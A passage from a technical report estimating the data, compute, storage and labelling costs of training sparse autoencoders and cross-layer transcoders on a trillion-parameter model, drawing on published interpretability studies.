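The theory isn't encouraging at this scale either. The guaranteed size of a coreset doesn't depend on the size of the data set, but it grows with the number of entries in the dictionary. A wide-target dictionary has 7.5 billion entries, so even one activation per entry would be about half of the planned 16 billion tokens. The formula gives a much larger number, about 5.6×10¹⁴ activations, for 10% accuracy with 95% confidence and a crude dictionary with five times the error of the best one. Feigin and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much lower, because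 most possible dictionaries never arise during training.

### How SAEs do with 1% of the activations

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed the question directly by training SAEs on one layer each of Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They used budgets of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and a reference budget of 500 million. The four SAE designs were ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens but averages k. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, but Qwen was tested only with the larger size.

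For the smaller budgets, they kept 1%, 5% or 10% of each new pool of activations, chosen either at random or by farthest-point sampling. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from everything already chosen. If it started at 0 and chose from 1, 2 and 10, it would pick 10 and then 2. It covers the activation space more evenly than random sampling, but it over-represents unusual activations and, unlike a coreset, has no weights to correct for that.

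The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and k = 80. Loss recovered is 100% if the model predicts text equally well with the SAE's reconstructions in place of its activations, and 0% if it does no better than with the activations set to zero. Each probe uses a single latent, and the labelling score is SAEBench's measure of automated interpretability.

| Tokens | Selection | Loss recovered | Probing | Labelling score | Active latents |
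|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Random | 97.9% | 73.2% | 0.815 | 80 |
| 5 million | Farthest-point | 95.1% | 73.3% | 0.819 | 51 |
| 25 million | Random | 98.5% | 78.7% | 0.833 | 81 |
| 25 million | Farthest-point | 97.4% | 72.4% | 0.845 | 55 |
| 50 million | Random | 98.5% | 72.9% | 0.835 | 80 |
| 50 million | Farthest-point | 97.9% | 73.9% | 0.853 | 58 |
| 500 million | All | 98.7% | 76.5% | 0.821 | 80 |

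With random sampling, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens comes within a percentage point of the reference on loss recovered, but it leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%. With 50 million tokens, the unrecovered share falls to 1.5%. Probing accuracy and the results of most tests that change latents inside the model vary with no clear trend.

Training on more data sometimes increased feature absorption. In BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 80, average absorption rose from 10% at 5 million tokens to 25% at 500 million. ReLU SAEs on Gemma also showed significantly more absorption at the full budget.

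Random sampling generally gave better reconstruction, but farthest-point sampling gave higher labelling scores in 79% of matched comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues link this to activation size. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the activations that farthest-point sampling chose had an average norm 29% larger than that of the full data, while the average norm of a random sample was almost the same as that of the full data.

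Another likely cause is that farthest-point sampling left fewer latents active, 51 instead of 80 in the first comparison. Having fewer active latents usually worsens reconstruction but makes the latents easier to describe. With random sampling at 5 million tokens, halving k from 160 to 80 raised the labelling score from 0.758 to 0.815, a much larger gain than farthest-point sampling produced at either setting. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same number of active latents.

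### The latents take longer to settle

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents. To check for this, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a reduced-data SAE with one in the 500-million-token reference, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. A latent counts as strictly matched if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities are above 0.7.

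| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

After training on 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma recovers nearly as much of the loss as the reference, but only one in 45 of its latents is a strict match. The two pairings match 67% of its latents to the same partners, but latents paired this way can still respond to different things when their similarity is low. In one weakly aligned pair from a ReLU SAE, the latent trained on 5 million tokens responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and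 LaTeX code.

These low rates probably arise because the SAEs divide up the same activations differently. Noise alone can't explain them, since by the known-codes estimate above, 5 million tokens would be enough to learn the average latent in a 16,384-latent dictionary almost perfectly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that random subsamples and the full data eventually lead to the same latents, but only if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned substantially different latents. Two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens might therefore match each other on far fewer than 100% of their latents, and without knowing their match rate, it is hard to tell how far 29% is from the best possible result.

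The rates may even overstate reproducibility. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, and a shared start would make their latents more likely to match.

### What the smaller budgets saved

Discarding 99% of the activations saved much less than 99% of the compute. The language model still processed all of the text, so generating the activations took as much compute as before.

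Ghosh and colleagues also say that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed. With their batch size of 2,048, the reference run takes about 244,000 steps. A 5-million-token run with the same number of steps would use each activation about 100 times and save no compute. But they also say that they used each activation only once, which would end the run after about 2,400 full batches and save 99% of the SAE's training compute.

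The number of active latents suggests that the runs were long. In the ReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty builds up over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would end with the penalty at about half strength. In full-length runs on Gemma with 16,384 latents, halving the strongest penalty raised the number of active latents from 84 to 271. The 5-million-token SAE had 83, so its penalty had probably reached full strength. The study therefore seems to measure how many different activations an SAE needs, not how much training it needs. If so, the training compute for the three targets is still 12dmT.

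With random sampling, a real run could process less text instead of generating activations and then discarding most of them. The results might be slightly worse, because the activations would come from fewer passages. Keeping 1% of a 500-million-token stream takes about ten tokens from each 1,024-token passage, whereas processing only 5 million tokens would cover a hundredth as many passages.

### Building a dictionary out of activations

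Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA; Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) needs very little data because it doesn't learn directions by gradient descent. It starts with a small dictionary of common activations and goes through the training data once.

1. Code the next activation with matching pursuit, using the current dictionary.
2. If the squared error is above a chosen threshold, scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary as a new latent.

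Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0), k = 1 and the threshold is 0.1. The activation (2, 0.2) has an error of 0.04, so the dictionary doesn't change. The activation (1, 0.4) has an error of 0.16, so (0.93, 0.37) becomes the second latent. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction. The order of the data also matters, because whether an activation adds a latent depends on what is already in the dictionary.

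Leask and colleagues say that ITDA needs about 1% of the tokens and 1% of the training time of an SAE. Their dictionaries performed best after 1.2 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs. The speedup they report on GPT-2 small is smaller than the 1% figure implies. ITDA took eight minutes and an SAE took two to eight hours, which makes ITDA 15 to 60 times faster.

They used a consumer GPU and a million activations to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. The largest models with openly released SAEs at the time had 27 billion parameters. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70B model has 17,939 latents, about a seventh as many as the basic target. Running standard benchmarks on models this large was too expensive, so the evidence that these latents are interpretable is a few hand-picked examples.

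On smaller models, ITDA clearly loses quality. It generally reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs on two Pythia models but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than SAEs. It also scored lower on interpretability than recent SAE designs. Leask and colleagues don't recommend it as a general replacement where SAEs already exist, but suggest it for very large models and for projects that need many dictionaries.

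The quality is probably lower in part because an activation rarely consists of a single feature. A latent copied from an activation with 100 active features mixes all 100 and may not closely resemble any of them. One latent in the Llama dictionary came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, and its strongest activations were on text about helping students. Each latent can be labeled with its source text, but this label doesn't show whether the latent responds to the word or its context.

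On Kimi K2, ITDA would cut the compute for running the model by a much larger factor than the compute for building the dictionary. If it kept activations at the same rate as in the Llama run, a million latents would take about 58 million tokens, 270 times fewer than the wide target's 16 billion. It would probably need more tokens than that, since fewer activations exceed the threshold as the dictionary fills up. The compute for building the dictionary would fall less because matching pursuit at k = 100 takes 100 passes over the dictionary for each activation. Even if the dictionary is half full on average, this would be only about 5.5 times less compute than fully sparse SAE training, or about 0.3% of pretraining compute instead of 1.5%.

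## Sharing work between layers and between models

The basic target needs 61 dictionaries, one for each layer of Kimi K2, and the wide target needs three times as many. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, which separate SAEs must relearn at each layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) compared adjacent layers in six Pythia models, a family of small open models built for research. Activations at adjacent layers pointed in more similar directions in the larger models. If that trend continues up to a trillion parameters, sharing work between layers would help most with frontier models.

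### Starting from a neighbour's dictionary

The simplest way to share work is to copy a trained SAE's weights to the next layer and continue training there. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) report from earlier experiments that this works both from early layers to late ones and from late to early. The further apart two layers are, the worse an SAE trained on one reconstructs activations from the other.

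The saving depends on how much training each copy needs. If one SAE trains from scratch and the others each need a fraction f of the usual tokens, the whole set costs

$$\frac{1+(L-1)f}{L}$$

times as much as L separate SAEs. For Kimi K2, that is 11% if f is a tenth and 51% if f is a half. A chain of copies would also be slow, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. If 13 evenly spaced layers trained from scratch, every other layer would be at most two layers from a finished SAE, but with f at a tenth the cost would rise to 29%.

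### One dictionary per group of layers

Group-SAE trains fewer dictionaries and uses each one for several layers.

1. Measure the average angle between the activations at each pair of layers, using 10 million tokens.
2. Merge the most similar layers into groups, judging two groups by their least similar pair of layers, until G groups remain.
3. Train one SAE per group, taking each activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

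To choose G, Ghilardi and colleagues find the largest angular distance within each group and average these distances across groups. They use the smallest G that keeps the average below 0.2, which is 36° on a scale where 1 means opposite directions. Because this is an average, a single-layer group, whose distance is zero, can offset a group with a much larger distance.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Saving on SAE training | Saving including activations |
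|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 50% | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 62.5% | 53.7% |

The last column is lower because the language model still has to process the same text.

The reconstruction errors were 10.8%, 13.8% and 18.2%, about 1.5 percentage points higher than with one SAE per layer. This is a relative increase of 9% to 16%, though Ghilardi and colleagues call it a slight decrease in quality. Automated interpretability scores barely changed, but they come from only 64 latents per SAE.

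Grouping layers gave 3% to 6% less reconstruction error than training a smaller SAE at every layer, which would save the same compute. When the reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, grouping also degraded the model's predictions 16% to 21% less.

At Pythia-1B's ratio of 2.7 layers per group, Kimi K2 would need 23 dictionaries instead of 61, and the basic target would take about 0.004% of pretraining compute instead of 0.011%, assuming fully sparse training. Grouping would save a smaller share of the wide target's compute, because two thirds of its dictionaries describe attention and MLP outputs. These don't accumulate from layer to layer, and the experiments covered only the residual stream. Grouping only the residual-stream dictionaries would lower the wide target from 1.5% of pretraining compute to 1.2%.

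### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers. This saves memory, but in a model with L layers each token provides L training examples, so training takes about as much compute as training L separate SAEs on the same text. Training on one randomly chosen layer per token would save compute, but this amounts to Group-SAE with a single group, which had the worst reconstruction of any grouping that Ghilardi and colleagues tried.

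With an expansion factor of 64, and 32 latents active, the reconstruction error was 8% to 11% on the Pythia models, 21% on Gemma 2 2B and 30% on Llama 3.2 3B. Lawson and colleagues consider the results comparable to those of single-layer SAEs.

They found that most latents were active at only one layer on any one token, but that layer differed from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones, since the residual stream preserves information. They measured the spread by treating each latent's activity as a distribution over layers and calculating its variance, which is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. The variance was about a hundred times larger over many tokens than on a single token.

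This suggests that the same dictionary directions are useful at several layers, but a token's sparse code has to be computed again at each one. Part of the effect may come from TopK, since a latent can drop out of the top 32 while its direction is still present in the activation. Lawson and colleagues also tested whether the layers use different coordinates, by applying learned maps that align each layer with the final layer. This didn't clearly make latents active at more layers.

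In larger models, more latents were active at several layers, which is encouraging for sharing a dictionary between layers. But a similar reconstruction error doesn't show that a shared dictionary finds the same features as separate ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that comparisons of shared dictionaries still need to establish what structure carries over between sites.

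### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually pretrain a base model and then fine-tune it to follow instructions. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two versions may represent most things the same way.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, applied an SAE trained on one middle layer of the base Mistral-7B model to the chat model. With no further training, this SAE preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as one trained on the chat model, though it used more active latents. The base model's SAE failed on unusually large activations, such as those of the token that starts a sequence. These made up less than 1% of all activations, but the errors on them spread to later computations.

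After further training on 5 million tokens, the base SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer active latents. The further training used 160 times fewer tokens but only about 10 times fewer optimiser steps, because its batches were smaller.

The transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount. Kissane and colleagues also didn't check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch.

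McDougall and colleagues used this method for Gemma Scope 2's chat-model dictionaries. They took user prompts from public data sets, had the chat models answer them, and fine-tuned the base SAEs on the resulting activations. This saved compute and let researchers compare the two versions' latents directly. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, uses the same approach to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

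### A new model every few months

Reuse is harder when a lab pretrains a new model from scratch, because the new model has its own coordinates. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn two affine maps (a matrix plus an offset) between the residual streams of models A and B. Call the matrices $P_{B\to A}$ and $P_{A\to B}$. An SAE trained on A then becomes an SAE for B with weights

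$$W_{\text{enc}}'=W_{\text{enc}}P_{B\to A},\qquad W_{\text{dec}}'=P_{A\to B}W_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transferred SAE reconstructs activations poorly without further training. Moving one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the transferred latents can't span every direction in the larger model's activations.

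A transferred SAE works better as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE transferred from Pythia-70M reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% fewer FLOPs than one trained from scratch, counting the FLOPs used to learn the maps between the models. For small dictionaries, learning the maps took more compute than it saved. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same family, trained on the same data.

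Suppose a lab releases three models a year and wants a wide set of dictionaries for each. If one model is newly pretrained, the other two are fine-tuned versions of it, and the set for each fine-tuned model needs 1/160 of the usual training, all three sets together need little more training than one full set. If all three models are newly pretrained and the Pythia saving holds, the three sets need as much training as 1.5 to 2.1 full sets.

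Reusing dictionaries is most useful for fine-tuned models, where training a new set is hardest to justify. Training a fully sparse wide set takes about 1.5% of the compute used to pretrain a model. Fine-tuning can take far less compute than pretraining, so a new set could require more compute than the fine-tuning itself.

Some releases fall between these cases. Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 have the same width, so maps between them wouldn't lose any dimensions, and the two matrices would have under 1% as many weights as a wide dictionary. But Kimi K3 has 32 more layers and combines their outputs differently, and Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3 in 24 attention layers. The experiments on small models are weak evidence of how well dictionaries would work after changes like these.

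### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Sharing can also increase the compute required. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which describes a token's activations at several layers with one sparse code. This suits features that persist through many layers or that several layers build up together. A crosscoder can represent such a feature with one latent, whereas separate SAEs would need one at each layer.

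However, each crosscoder latent needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction for every layer. A crosscoder that covers L layers therefore has L times as many weights as L single-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents.

A cross-layer transcoder is a related design for tracing circuits. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, just before the MLP, and helps to predict the output of that MLP and every later one. If $z_\ell$ is the sparse code at layer ℓ, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ′, leaving out the offset, is

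$$\hat y_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}z_\ell.$$

With three layers, the latents at layer 1 need three decoder matrices, those at layer 2 need two, and those at layer 3 need one. In general, the number of decoder matrices is

$$L+(L-1)+\dots+1=\frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

Each decoder matrix has dm weights, so the number of decoder weights grows with L², while the number of encoder weights grows only with L. Kimi K2 has L = 61 layers, which gives 1,891 decoder matrices. With the basic target's 131,072 latents per layer, these matrices would hold 1.78 trillion weights, more than Kimi K2 itself. With a million latents per layer, they would hold 14 trillion.

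The table compares this cross-layer transcoder with 61 separate transcoders, each trained on 3 billion tokens with 100 active latents per layer. The memory figures assume bf16 weights and gradients and 8-bit averages.

| | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrices | 61 | 61 |
| Decoder matrices | 61 | 1,891 |
| Total weights | 115 billion | 1.83 trillion |
| Dense training, relative to pretraining | 0.07% | 1.1% |
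| Fully sparse training, relative to pretraining | 0.011% | 0.012% |
| H100s needed for weights and optimiser | About 8, or 1 if trained in turn | About 130 |

### Why sparse training is nearly linear in L

Sparse kernels remove almost all the extra arithmetic. The encoders take 2dmL FLOPs per token, while each decoder matrix takes part in three sparse products of 2dk FLOPs each. Dividing the decoder work by the encoder work gives

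$$\frac{3dk\,L(L+1)}{2dm\,L}=\frac{3k(L+1)}{2m}.$$

In Kimi K2, the decoders need 7% as much arithmetic as the encoders. The two would be equal in a model with about 870 layers, so for current models the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, L. McDougall and colleagues report the same for Gemma Scope 2, where sparse kernels reduced the growth of effective FLOPs from quadratic to approximately linear.

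The number of weights still grows with L², and Adam updates all of them after every batch. On 130 H100s, updating 1.83 trillion weights would take at least 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for 4,096 tokens, the batch size in Gemma Scope 2, would take about 10 milliseconds at 40% utilisation. With 131,072 tokens per batch, the arithmetic would take about 0.3 seconds, and the weight update would take a much smaller share of the time.

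McDougall and colleagues also shortened training by building their multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer dictionaries produced many duplicates, because the same concept often had a latent at several layers. So they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they kept, excluded the most similar latents at later layers. They allowed many active latents at first and lowered the limit over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder they tracked, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that the single-layer latents were already good approximations.

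Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. It includes crosscoders for every model size, but they cover only four layers. Each crosscoder latent writes only to its own layer and later ones, so four layers need 10 sets of decoder weights, whereas all 62 layers of the 27B model would need 1,953.

### GPU-hours and quality

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give cost estimates for two Gemma 2 models, assuming 50% utilisation and no sparse kernels.

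| Model | Latents, all layers | Tokens | FLOPs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8×10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9×10²¹ | 3,844 |

Applying six FLOPs per weight per token to the weight count above gives results within 6% of theirs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost about $420 and $7,700. Training the cross-layer transcoder for Kimi K2 densely at 40% utilisation would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, or $46,000.

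Actual runs may be much less efficient. *CLT-Forge* reports training a cross-layer transcoder on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents per layer and 300 million tokens, in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Even if every product was dense, the run used only about 7.5% of the chips' peak speed. At that efficiency, the dense run for Kimi K2 would cost about $245,000. Communication is one likely reason for the low efficiency, since Ameisen and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder uses L times as much network bandwidth per chip as separate transcoders.

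They argue that cross-layer transcoders are still worth the compute. With the same training compute, these did as well as separate transcoders for each layer on some measures and better on others, because they needed fewer latents in total. When the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced all the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of a set of moderately difficult test prompts that the original model had answered correctly.

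Linking layers can also produce misleading explanations. Suppose a model uses A to compute B in one layer, then uses B to compute C in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce C without a latent for B by letting the latent for A write directly to the later layer. A sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it uses fewer active latents. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

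Ameisen and colleagues suggest a design with fewer weights, which they haven't tested. Each latent would have one decoder direction, and linear maps shared by all latents would carry it to later layers. For Kimi K2, a separate map for each pair of layers would take 94 billion weights, and the whole transcoder would have about 210 billion instead of 1.83 trillion. The design would work only if all the latents at a layer change in the same way as they pass through later layers.

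## Collecting activations and labelling latents

Researchers have to run the language model to collect activations before they can train a dictionary on them, and then work out what the dictionary's latents mean. Training on fewer tokens would reduce the compute needed to collect activations, and learning fewer latents would reduce the labelling work, but a faster dictionary algorithm doesn't change either.

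### One forward pass over existing text

An SAE needs the model's activations but not its gradients, so collecting the activations takes only a forward pass. A forward pass takes two FLOPs per active parameter per token, a third of what pretraining takes. For Kimi K2, collecting activations on 3 billion tokens takes 2.0×10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.0065% of pretraining compute.

Using existing text also makes the pass fast, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished passage at once, a step called prefill. When it writes new text, it produces one token at a time, and the hardware spends most of its time reading weights from memory. Even dictionaries trained on a model's own answers, such as McDougall and colleagues' chat-model dictionaries, require this slow step only once, because a program can save the answers as text and collect the activations by prefill later.

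The best public evidence on cost comes from Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the reference model that reasons at length before it answers. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer on 3 billion tokens. Each machine had eight GPUs and processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished in about six hours. That is about 480 GPU-hours, or $950 at $2 per GPU-hour. The arithmetic for training the basic target takes about 1,400 GPU-hours with dense steps and 240 with fully sparse ones, so collection could cost more than training if the steps are fully sparse.

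Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models fast, to copy each activation to a spare buffer on the GPU so that the model can keep running. Other processes then move the activations to main memory, sort the mixed batches back into separate documents, and write them to disk. A simpler approach on the same machines would have taken closer to a week. 14,000 tokens per second is only about 11% of the peak speed of eight H800s, so there may be room for improvement.

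Goodfire saved activations from one layer, but the model computes all 61 layers in the same pass. Running the model separately for each layer would take 29,000 GPU-hours and cost $58,000, about 20 times as much as training the basic target. Saving every layer's activations in one pass avoids the repeated runs if the disks can write fast enough. Goodfire's compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes each, compared with 14 kilobytes each uncompressed (7,168 16-bit numbers). The table applies the same speed and compression to the three targets.

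| Target | GPU-hours | Cost | Storage | Writing speed per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 480 | $950 | 2.0 PB | 9.4 GB/s |
| Wide | 2,500 | $5,100 | 32 PB | 28 GB/s |
| Near-complete | 160,000 | $320,000 | 670 PB | 9.4 GB/s |

With ten machines, the wide target would need disks that can absorb 280 gigabytes per second. Slower disks would hold up the GPUs.

### Storing activations or regenerating them

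Google DeepMind has stored this much before. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) for Gemma Scope, and McDougall and colleagues about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2. The wide target would need less than a third of the Gemma Scope 2 total in Goodfire's compact format, but 84 petabytes in the uncompressed 32-bit numbers that Lieberum and colleagues used.

The alternative is to train on activations as the model produces them, then discard them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general. It doesn't seem to hold for Kimi K2 if all the dictionaries can share one pass through the model. Suppose rented cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping one layer of Goodfire's data for ten days then costs $220, well below the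 $950 cost of regenerating it. Keeping all 61 layers costs $13,000, but regenerating them still costs $950. A lab that owns its disks would pay much less for storage, though probably not a hundred times less.

To share one pass, the researchers would have to train all the dictionaries at the same time and choose their settings in advance. Each eight-GPU machine running Kimi K2 would supply activations to about 24 GPUs doing dense training for the basic target, or about 580 for the wide target. Lieberum and colleagues preferred to store activations so that they could retrain with different sparsity levels whenever they wanted. On Kimi K2, though, another pass to retrain the wide target with new settings would cost $5,100, which is small next to the $370,000 for dense training.

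### How a language model labels a latent

A trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. The usual way to name a direction is to show a language model examples of text on which the corresponding latent is active and ask what they have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that does this in three steps.

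1. Run the dictionary over 10 million tokens and record where each latent is active.
2. Show Llama 3.1 70B 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model along with new examples, and test whether it can tell which ones activate the latent.

Collecting activations takes little compute, even for the wide target. Encoding 10 million tokens with all 183 dictionaries would take about 20 GPU-hours. But rare latents may not activate in the sampled text. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of latents in a 131,072-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never activated in their sample. This fell to 1% when they used text closer to the dictionary's training data.

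The third step matters because a plausible description can be wrong. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (2024). The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues compare several ways of detecting such errors.

- **Detection** asks whether a whole passage activates the latent.
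- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in a passage and asks whether they are the active ones.
- **Simulation**, an older method, asks for the latent's strength on every token.
- **Embedding** uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to each passage.

Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding.

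All four tests treat a latent as a response to the input, but some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple pattern. They score such latents by increasing their strength and checking whether the resulting text fits the description. This method is also closer to the intervention test for whether a model uses a latent, but it requires generating text, which is slow.

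### The price of 192 million labels

The wide target has 192 million latents and the basic target has 8 million. The table shows published costs per latent multiplied by these numbers. The first five rows use prices from Paulo and colleagues, with 100 test examples per latent. These prices are for Llama 70B, except for embedding, which uses a small embedding model.

| Step | Cost per latent | Basic target | Wide target |
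|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a description | $0.0002 | $1,600 | $38,000 |
| Embedding score | $0.0005 | $4,000 | $96,000 |
| Detection score | $0.0059 | $47,000 | $1.1 million |
| Fuzzing score | $0.0068 | $54,000 | $1.3 million |
| Simulation score, token by token | $0.187 | $1.5 million | $36 million |
| Repeated testing by an agent, small model | $0.006 | $48,000 | $1.2 million |
| Description and evaluation with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | $0.0235 | $190,000 | $4.5 million |

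The agent row comes from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), in which a model proposes a description, tests it on new text and revises it. This takes 13 calls per latent and costs 34 times as much as asking once. With frontier models it costs up to $0.13 per latent, or $25 million for the wide target. The last row comes from *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026).

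Checking the descriptions costs far more than writing them. Writing a description and scoring it by both detection and fuzzing costs about 1.3 cents, of which the writing accounts for 0.02 cents. For the wide target, labelling costs $2.5 million, which is nearly seven times the cost of dense training and 40 times the ideal cost of fully sparse training. It is about 60% of the cost of pretraining Kimi K2, which is $4.2 million on the same assumptions. For the basic target, labelling costs about 35 times as much as dense training.

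These 2024 prices are still relevant, but the same money now buys a better labeller. Paulo and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $0.35 per million input tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model. Running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking costs about $0.32 per million at Goodfire's prefill speed and $2 per GPU-hour. Computing the two scores with it would mean processing 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 15% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute. Around 70% of those tokens can be cached, so a careful program could use much less compute.

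The cost with a commercial model depends mainly on its price per token. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents in a structured pattern language, gives the cost of the same labelling job as $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. By EleutherAI's token counts, every dollar charged per million input tokens adds about $185,000 to the cost of writing all the descriptions for the wide target and $7 million to the cost of the two scores.

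Actual costs can also exceed such estimates. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, found that the judge's output was 2.2 times as long as an earlier estimate. The estimate was based on latents that were easy to interpret, and the judge wrote much longer answers for ambiguous ones. The measured cost was about 20 cents per latent. At that rate, the wide target would cost $39 million.

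The simplest way to save money is to score only a sample of the labels. Scoring 1,000 latents from each of the wide target's 183 dictionaries by detection and fuzzing would cost about $2,300 and give a good estimate of each dictionary's average quality. It wouldn't show which unscored labels are wrong, so a researcher would have to check one of those before relying on it.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe latents without using text examples. They add a latent's decoder direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to write the description. With a 27-billion-parameter model and an early layer, the generated descriptions agreed with the reference descriptions for 52% to 56% of latents sampled from the whole dictionary, and for 80% of latents near the dictionary's start, which tend to be broader. For a late layer, agreement on the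 whole-dictionary samples was at most 27%. The references are machine-written, so disagreement doesn't always mean an error, but Meng and colleagues tested only latents whose references had passed a quality filter. The method replaces the usual way of writing descriptions, which is the cheap part of labelling, but checking whether a description is right still requires paying for scoring.

### Labelling only the latents that matter

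Most users won't need 192 million labels. A team studying deception, for example, could run the dictionaries on transcripts of deceptive behaviour and label only the latents involved. The team would still need to select among the active latents, since with k = 100 a single token activates 18,300 of them across the wide target's dictionaries.

Chen, He and Mesgarani rank latents by their estimated effect on the model's output before labelling any. They run two versions of a prompt, one of them altered to remove the behaviour under study. For each latent, they multiply the change in its strength between the two versions by its decoder directions, then use gradients to estimate how much that change affects the answer. They tested this with cross-layer transcoders on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, using two standard tasks, one of which is working out which person a sentence refers to.

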